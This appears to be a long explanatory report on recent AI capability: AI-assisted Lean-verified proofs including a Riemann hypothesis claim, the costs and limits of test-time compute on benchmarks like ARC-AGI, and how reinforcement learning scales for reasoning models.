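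Famous problems are safer in this respect because other people have usually already written and checked the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, well over a year before the AI-assisted proof of November 2026. The American Institute of Mathematics has a list of open problems written in Lean with "sorry" where each proof should go. Anyone who replaces a "sorry" with a proof can have it checked within hours or days, even if the problem has been open for a century.

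Until recently, writing the formal proof was the most laborious part. In 2021, mathematicians used Lean to verify a difficult result by the leading mathematician Peter Scholze, a task that took a team about six months. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) treated this as the first real contribution of proof assistants to the forefront of research. AI systems now write most of the Lean code.

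### Navier–Stokes

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven "Millennium" problems. It has so far recognised a solution to only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or whether the equations can break down, for example because the speed at some point becomes infinite. The institute's official wording allows a proof of breakdown to include a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

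OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI agents had resolved a version of the problem with such a force. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked on the problem in a personal capacity. Buckmaster and Alpöge built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, and Buckmaster also reported Lean-verified proofs.

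It is hard to establish how much human mathematicians contributed to the work of OpenAI's agents. Buckmaster had been in contact with the company before the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he alleges Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because of Alpöge's employer. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

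The claim is probably right but not yet settled. Todd wrote in late October that the result still lacked formal validation, which could take several years. A month later, Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, still wrote that AI "may" have solved the problem.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The Next Web's report on the release mentions a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. In November, Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted that confirming the solutions could take time.

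The number 722 is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model attempted, and the manuscripts surely vary in importance. Use by other mathematicians is better evidence of their value, and some already use them. *Linear forms in logarithms of rational numbers* (November 2026) copies 1,604 files unchanged from an earlier Lean proof and adds 300 of its own. Some files are labeled "OAI", so they probably come from OpenAI's release. At several points, the paper also follows the Lean proof's method instead of a more usual argument.

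The most important reader so far was Alpöge, who recognised in one of OpenAI's arguments part of a method he thought might work on the Riemann hypothesis.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any limit. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula overestimates the count by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error is always at most about the square root of the limit (here a million) times a factor that grows slowly.

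Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself makes no sense. The function is zero at the negative even integers. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½, which places them on a single "critical line".

**The August result.** In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the attempt it proved that more than two thirds of these zeros lie on the line and are "simple", meaning not repeated. Brian Conrey's well-known 1989 theorem had reached two fifths. Anthropic says that Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman checked it, and another colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version.

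Other mathematicians quickly built on this result. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and a paper by Knausgård from October that raises the share to 67.35%. Scientific American reported that mathematicians were impressed, but judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions. The work took about six weeks.

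The proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement, in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting each root as many times as it repeats. To limit the number of points, N, that have some property, a mathematician builds a polynomial of degree d with a root repeated m times at every such point. Then mN can't exceed d, so N is at most d/m, and more repetition gives a tighter limit for the same degree. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each root repeats 50 times, there are at most 20 such points.

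Finding repeated roots requires derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. To deal with primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a million for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this line alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

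Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since set out the central argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the proof constructs objects that must be divisible by very high powers but can't be very large. These two requirements are in tension (for example, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ is either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰), and that tension eventually produces the ½ in Riemann's statement.

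Alpöge himself contributed substantially by choosing the problem, seeing how two ideas might combine in a simplified setting, and steering Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He has little command of some of the mathematics it used, and he warned that parts of his account paraphrase a machine-written summary that might make no sense.

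Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. Two tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, and several independent kernels accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound, according to the full statement in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026).

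This is very strong evidence. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic, which had listed its shares on the stock market that same week.

Almost nobody could learn anything from the original files. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that there were more than 175,000 of them, and only one contained comments. The final argument makes up just 6.6% of the whole, and the rest builds the tools it relies on, including much established theory that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers who tried to remove unused code found they could cut at most about 8%.

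On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines for readers and one of about 76,000. Claude wrote all of the code and documentation under their direction. Sernau had the definitions expanded into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that spanned the old files, and repackaged the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished checking the compact version a day later and found no errors.

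Explanations in ordinary mathematical language are following. Rubinstein's draft, written with help from three companies' AI systems, ran to 265 pages in late November and still had gaps. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note on the core of the argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

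**Recognition.** As of early December, the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*), so the delay is no reason to doubt the proof. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

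An extension of the result is less well established. On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced that the method also works for a broader class of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that the Lean code for this extension compiles but assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and that someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems.

| Claim | Who makes it | Form of the proof | Human part | Status at latest report |
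|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI | Lean | Disputed | Not yet validated (October) |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | Papers, many with Lean proofs | Little detail available | Confirmation under way (November) |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude | Lean, with partial written accounts | Problem, early ideas and direction | Lean proof certified; prize undecided (December) |

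### What mathematicians still want

These results are strong evidence that AI systems can search for and write out very long proofs when software can check every step. One objection is that laboratories may be choosing famous problems that happen to suit AI and not reporting on the rest. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He points out that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as the one to watch. This is a good answer for the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't show how often AI systems fail on other problems.

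Mathematicians' main complaint is that the proof is hard to understand. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it yet. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports a wider worry that unreadable proofs may teach the field little. Sernau's and Holtz's simplifications have made that worry look less serious than it did in November, but a six-page outline is still far from a proof that a specialist can follow from start to finish.

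Understanding a proof matters because a good one is often useful beyond the theorem it proves. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told Scientific American that a proof people understood could supply the missing connections between areas of mathematics that are only partly linked so far. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who checked the Lean files himself, expects mathematicians to spend years working out how to apply the ideas.

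Choosing the questions is also still mostly human work. Riemann posed this one, and Alpöge decided it was time to attack it. He praises people at OpenAI for their "good taste" in selecting problems, a skill that a kernel can't score. The August theorem is a partial exception, because Claude found it while failing at something else and recognised that it was worth writing up.

There is less evidence that AI can build new theory, meaning the definitions and general ideas that let later mathematicians ask better questions. Most of the 17 million lines formalize existing theory in Lean. The chain of theta lifts may be a new tool of lasting use, but mathematicians will only know once they have tried it on other problems.

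## Spending more computation on each answer

A trained model can get better results if its user pays for more test-time compute. The amount varies enormously. Chollet and colleagues report that on one puzzle from the first version of ARC-AGI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which spends longer on each problem, used 138,000. The extra tokens were unnecessary on that puzzle, but on harder ones they can determine whether the model succeeds.

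### One attempt or many

The simplest way to spend more computation on an answer is to have the model write a longer chain of thought. For example, a model asked to seat 60 wedding guests at eight tables, with a long list of people who must not sit together, can write a plan, check it against the list, and move one of two feuding cousins it finds at the same table. All the computation goes into one line of work, so if the model starts with a bad arrangement, it has to detect the problem and back out by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, warns that errors accumulate in very long chains and that the best length depends on the difficulty of the problem.

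The model can also make many separate attempts and use a rule to pick one. If the answer is a number, the rule can be a vote, which works well when the wrong answers are scattered. If 30% of attempts reach the right number and the rest are spread across dozens of wrong ones, the right number wins easily. But if 40% of attempts make the same tempting mistake, the resulting wrong number wins, and more attempts only make that more certain. Voting doesn't work for the wedding seating plan, because two good plans will almost never be identical.

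A checker would work there. A short program can compare each plan with the list and accept or reject it. If the checker never makes a mistake, one success is enough, and the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40% with 10 attempts, 92% with 50 and over 99% with 100. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 can therefore become quite reliable, provided that something can recognise its one success. In mathematics, Lean's kernel does this job.

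Tree search spends the computation on unfinished attempts. The model fills the first two tables in several different ways, a program estimates how promising each partial plan is, and the model continues the better ones. The estimate may come from another model that scores partial plans, or the first model can complete each plan many times while the program counts how often the result is valid.

The program also has to decide when to go back to a branch it has neglected. One common rule chooses the branch with the highest value of

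Q + c√(ln n / m),

where Q is the branch's success rate so far, m is the number of times the program has tried it, n is the number of tries across all the branches, and c controls how strongly the rule favours neglected branches. Suppose c is 0.5. Branch A has succeeded in 40% of 50 tries, and branch B in 30% of 5. A gets 0.54 and B gets 0.75, so the program tries B next, since five tries say little about how good it is.

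Tree search can waste less effort than running separate attempts to completion, but it can also discard the solution. Hariri, Chen and colleagues point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) that once a search has discarded every partial answer that leads to a correct one, no amount of later computation can recover it.

### Refining a program and keeping notes

A refinement loop makes use of failed attempts. For an ARC-AGI puzzle, the model writes a small program that should turn each example input into its output, and the harness runs it. In the earlier puzzle, where closed shapes turn red inside, a program that fills the shape on the left would get the first example right and the second wrong. The harness sends the failure back to the model, which revises the program, and the loop repeats until the program reproduces every example. The examples are an imperfect check, because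 a program can fit all of them and still use the wrong rule.

Chollet and colleagues call these loops the defining theme of the 2025 ARC Prize. They verified a harness from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on version 2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Even very small networks can gain from refinement. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and improves its answer in up to 16 steps. It scored 45% on version 1, but only 8% on version 2.

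A long agent run can produce more text than fits in the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. The agent then needs notes or a summary of what it has done. These can improve the result and save computation, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A nearly full context window can also slightly impair a model's performance, according to OpenAI, so a summary may help even before the window is full.

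### Why fifty attempts may not be enough

The 92% in the example depends on a perfect checker. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and 950 are wrong, so the checker accepts 50 right answers and about 48 wrong ones. An accepted answer picked at random is then right only about half the time, and more attempts wouldn't change that proportion. If the checker scores the answers and the user takes the one with the highest score, extra attempts can make the result worse, because each is another chance to produce a wrong answer that the checker scores above the right ones.

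Hariri and colleagues had 20 model configurations attempt each of 120 competition mathematics problems 80 times. For the median configuration, a single attempt was right 56% of the time, while at least one of the 80 attempts was right on 82% of the problems.

Choosing that answer was much harder. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, the strongest model on single attempts, the results were:

| Method | Problems correct |
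|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.6% |
| Vote among 80 attempts | 78.3% |
| Attempt with the highest average token probability | 65.8% |
| Choice by a grader with the answer key | 89.2% |
| At least one correct answer among 80 | 91.7% |

Voting over 80 times as many attempts raised the score by less than three points. Choosing answers by the model's own confidence, measured by average token probability, lowered it by almost ten. The grader that had the answer key did well, but this method can't be used on new problems because nobody has the answers yet.

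A better checker picks a correct attempt more often. In another experiment, on 186 newer problems, Qwen3.6 graded each attempt's reasoning without seeing the correct answer. When it graded its own attempts, selecting by grade gave the correct answer on 86.6% of the problems, 8 points below the 94.6% that had at least one correct attempt. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the gap was 12 to 16 points, depending on how much effort the model used.

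The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. But real attempts come from one model with the same knowledge gaps and recurring errors, so they tend to fail on the same questions. Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b 80 times at high effort on each of 3,600 questions from many academic fields, and its average accuracy was 45%. If every attempt had an independent 45% chance of success, the model would almost certainly have solved every question at least once. Instead, it never solved 650 of them and solved 341 all 80 times.

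Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of the problems and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, as in the first example, but 50 attempts at each problem will solve about 50% of the problems instead of 92%. The formula is still right for each problem if p is the chance of solving that problem, but it gives the wrong result if p is the average. Each failure is also evidence that the model can't solve that problem at all.

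### Diminishing returns

Over a wide range, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of test-time compute, so each doubling adds about the same number of points, and each extra point takes more compute than the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%, and that the full curve is S-shaped.

OpenAI's o3 gave an early and expensive demonstration in December 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI asked for tests with 6 samples per puzzle and with 1,024. With 6 samples, o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles at a total cost of $2,680, or about $27 per puzzle. With 172 times the computation, it scored 87.5%. That is about 7.4 doublings for 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. (o3 had trained on the benchmark's public training puzzles,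 as Chollet said in the statement that Willison quotes, but this applies to both scores.)

Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, shows the same flattening at much lower prices. These are its scores and costs per puzzle, from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0%, $0.67 | 62.2%, $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5%, $0.91 | 71.7%, $2.39 |
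| High | 92.0%, $1.04 | 72.1%, $2.74 |
| Max | 92.5%, $2.33 | No score (timeouts) |

On version 2, moving from low to medium effort costs 42% more and adds over nine points, but the next step adds less than half a point. On version 1, maximum effort costs more than twice as much as high effort and adds another half point, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

The curve flattens later on harder tests. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 open models and finds that the curve flattens early on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and much later on competition problems and graduate-level science. The study also concludes that more computation can't solve a problem that is too complex for the model. Its curves are weaker evidence about what happens when one model thinks for longer, because they compare different models at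 a single setting. However, gpt-oss-20b's 650 unsolved questions support the study's conclusion.

### What an answer costs

The cost of reaching a given score on ARC-AGI-1 has fallen very quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) compares o3's high-compute result, which cost about $4,500 per puzzle, with GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 90.5% a year later, which cost about $12 per puzzle. The paper attributes most of this 390-fold fall to fewer parallel attempts. Nearly all of the $4,500 was spent on raising o3's score by the last 12 percentage points.

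The cheaper o3 result, 75.7% at $27 per puzzle, is a fairer starting point. Opus 4.8 at low effort later scored 88.0% at $0.67 per puzzle, which is still a 40-fold fall in cost. Some of that fall may come from training on similar puzzles, so the cost of reasoning in general has probably fallen more slowly.

On ARC-AGI-3, more effort can actually lower the bill. ARC Prize published these scores and total costs for GPT-6 Astra's four highest settings:

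| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 24 points higher at maximum effort than at medium, and the cost was 46% lower. The cost fell because Astra solved the games in fewer actions at higher effort, which meant fewer calls to the model. In the Provider Adapter harness, the cost was lower still, and the effort setting barely affected the score.

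This is consistent with diminishing returns, because the effort setting doesn't measure total computation. In a long task, a model that thinks too little at each step can waste far more computation on unnecessary steps than it saves by thinking less.

### Will the best results stay expensive?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord argues that they may be, and that the familiar charts of AI progress hide the problem. METR measures a model's time horizon by letting it use more computation until its performance stops improving, with little regard to cost. Ord divides the cost of a task by the time a skilled human would need for it, which gives the AI an hourly rate.

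On METR's chart, GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The two-hour tasks are less than three times as long, but each costs roughly 25 times as much in total. At the limit of its ability, o3 costs $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer, and it fails half the time. A human who works eight times as long costs about eight times as much, whereas every AI agent's curve on the chart eventually flattens.

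Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, even at each model's cheapest point. He considers this moderate evidence that rising spending accounts for part of the trend in time horizons, and that practical use will lag further and further behind that trend. The chart covers few models, and its prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may be several times too high.

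He thinks training won't easily remove the cost. His *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* estimates that 100 times more computation per answer brings as much improvement as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If that's right, future gains would require much longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but someone has to pay for long reasoning for every answer.

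One reply is that larger tasks naturally take more compute. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes measuring the cost of an AI's work as a share of what a human would charge for the same task. If an AI spends eight times as much on a task that takes a human eight times as long, that share stays the same and the extra spending isn't unsustainable. Redwood suspects that this describes most of the progress in 2025. The paper's curves are invented for illustration, though, and Ord's hourly rates already allow for the length of the task, so GPT-5 really did become worse value as it approached its limit. Redwood's measure is still a good way to test whether each new model can do longer tasks at the same share of the human cost.

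Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that a new ability can be expensive at first, but that its price should fall soon afterwards. To score 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that costs fall "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

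The price of the same ability falls because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, newer models write less to reach the same answer, and chips improve. Ord's comparison can't show this decline because it uses models that were among the best when they came out and doesn't track the price of the same ability afterwards.

Studies disagree widely about how fast prices have fallen. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, from 2025, cites earlier work by Epoch AI in which prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance, but finds much smaller falls among openly licensed models. The prices of proprietary models may partly reflect competition, since a company can cut its price when a cheap open model appears even if its own costs haven't changed. Epoch AI now considers its earlier work poor evidence on this question,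 because that work left out reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to training aimed at benchmarks. The newer estimate is also vulnerable to such training, though less so, since small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

Epoch AI has the better case on how long high prices last, though Ord has a good case about prices at release. Suppose that when AI can first do a job, it costs ten times as much as a human. If its price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it will match the human price after 12 to 17 months. A forecast of when AI will be able to do a job may therefore come true about a year before using AI for that job makes commercial sense.

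### How much more this can give

Redwood Research guesses that, on tasks that are easy to check, 8 times as much computation could double the length of task an AI can complete, once the easiest gains are gone. At that rate, three doublings would take roughly 512 times as much computation (8 × 8 × 8).

Suppose an AI does a job at 1% of the human cost. At this rate, a task ten times as long would cost about 1,000 times as much with the AI but only ten times as much with a human, so the two would cost the same. If the AI starts at 10% of the human cost, it reaches the human price on tasks only about three times as long. Either gain in task length happens only once, because the user can't raise spending to the human cost a second time.

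Lower prices would add to this. If prices keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the same budget would cover tasks 1.7 to 2.2 times as long each year. However, most of that gain would come from better models and chips.

A developer may be happy to spend far more than a mathematician's salary on a famous open problem with a reliable checker, so developers can increase computation further there than in ordinary work, where the price of human labor may limit spending. Where no good checker exists, more computation will probably stop helping sooner, since extra attempts bring little benefit if nobody can tell which one is right.

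On these assumptions, more computation per answer could let today's models complete easily checked tasks about three to ten times as long as those they can do now. Larger gains will require models that get more out of each token, or that can solve problems today's models fail 80 times in a row.

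## Training models to reason with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the training behind reasoning models, clearly improves how well models perform with a given number of tokens. According to *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much of this training as o1 and needed only about a third as many tokens to match o1's scores. Researchers disagree about whether the training also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Forecasts depend on whether it does, and on how much more of this training developers can afford.

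### One training step

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. The model attempts it eight times. In six attempts, it adds the 333 multiples of 3 to the 200 multiples of 5 and answers 533, which counts the 66 multiples of 15 twice. In the other two, it also subtracts those 66 and answers 467. A program compares each answer with the answer key and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

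The group's average score is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then adjusts the weights to make every token in the right attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong attempts slightly less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The next time the model counts things that fall into two groups, it will be a little more likely to check for overlap.

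Because the average reflects how hard the problem is for this particular model, a right answer counts for more when it is rare:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Average score | Push for each right attempt | Push for each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | |

(A common version, GRPO, also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's scores.)

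The signal is crude because the algorithm makes everything in a right attempt more likely, including any pointless detour. Over many thousands of attempts, though, pointless detours should appear about as often in wrong attempts as in right ones, so the increases and decreases in their likelihood mostly cancel out. Checking for overlap appears more often in right attempts, so training makes it more likely overall.

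If all eight attempts at a problem succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, dropped such groups and stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. A model that solves a very hard problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, so nearly all the computation spent on that problem is wasted.

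The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without showing it worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, the company first trained a model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to improve its performance and make its language more consistent. Next it trained the model on selected answers, including ordinary writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also aimed to make it helpful and harmless.

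### How far more training helps

Developers can predict the result of a large pretraining run from small ones. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) looking for a similar rule for reinforcement learning. They found that the share of correct answers follows an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ),

where C is the computation spent so far, R₀ is the score before training, and A is the ceiling, the score that the model would approach with unlimited computation. M is the computation that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A therefore says how good the model can get with this method, while M and B say how efficiently it gets there.

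Here are two invented training methods that both start at 20%, have a ceiling of 60% and reach the halfway point after 4,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33% | 28% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 47% | 52% |
| 16,000 | 52% | 58% |
| 32,000 | 56% | 59% |

A developer who stopped after 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues found that some real methods that led at first were later overtaken, and that fitting the curve helped to identify the better method early. In their largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion weights closely predicted the next 50,000.

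The ceiling can move. In one experiment, it rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the researchers made the calculations in the model's last layer more precise. The software that generates the attempts and the software that adjusts the weights had been giving slightly different probabilities for the same token, and reinforcement learning is very sensitive to such mismatches. The same fix made little difference to the small model after the researchers had improved the rest of the method. Longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-weight one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning computation.

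So the ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one method. A flattening curve is good evidence about that training run, but the developer will probably change all three before the next one. The study also tested the model mainly on mathematics problems from the same collection as its training problems, so its curves don't establish that gains on other problems are equally predictable.

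A successor study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training on a 14-billion-weight model: the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation, which has no ceiling. Over those steps, the two were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, using almost twice the computation. The version that practised only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the version that practised mathematics and coding levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

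Charts from AI companies call for caution because a trend that looks straight may be the middle of an S-curve, which later levels off. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the model's success rate on its training problems rising in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps, with smooth gains on problems it had not practised. Meta gives no absolute amounts of computation, so an outsider can't tell how soon the gains will level off.

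The limit of what reinforcement learning can achieve probably also depends on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied this with chess, where software can verify every move. Performance after reinforcement learning was predictable from the model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. As extra pretraining reduced the loss by less and less, the gains after reinforcement learning shrank too. Chess is much narrower than general reasoning, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning can't make up for stalled pretraining indefinitely.

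### The end of cheap growth

Developers could increase this training very quickly at first because they had started with so little of it. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining. If pretraining costs 100 units, the arithmetic of growing reinforcement learning tenfold at a time looks like this:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training | Growth in total |
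|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |

The first tenfold increase is almost free, but the third requires more than five times as much computation for the whole training run.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argued that progress might soon slow. OpenAI had increased the computation it used for reinforcement learning about tenfold between o1 and o3, released four months apart, while total training computation at the leading companies was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, reinforcement learning would catch up with total computation within perhaps a year, and could then grow only as fast as the total.

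Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about 20% as much as pretraining, well above the 3.75% for R1-Zero. The R1-Zero figure measures chip time, which probably overstates reinforcement learning's share of the actual calculation, since Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. If reinforcement learning grows tenfold every four months, it would catch up with pretraining only about three months later if it started from 3.75% instead of 20%.

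Some companies appear to have reached that point. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, passed that point with its Composer 1.5 model, though this is a second-hand account on a company blog.

Ord reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. He estimated that reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that another such increase would multiply the total cost by a million. He expected "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which growth would no longer be cheap. The early-2026 essay on METR's time horizons applied the same reasoning to the length of tasks AI can complete, and forecast that growth would return to its slower, pre-2024 pace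 by 2027.

The slowdown had not appeared on checkable tasks by late 2026. METR's November update still found rapid gains on these tasks, and the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath rose greatly during the year. The essay's forecast covers another year, but a prediction that reasoning would stall in 2026 would have been badly wrong.

The argument about computation may still be right, because developers had other ways to improve their models, such as pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and so went 18 months without a gain from pretraining. OpenAI's perplexity figures fit this account, and pretraining has since been improving again.

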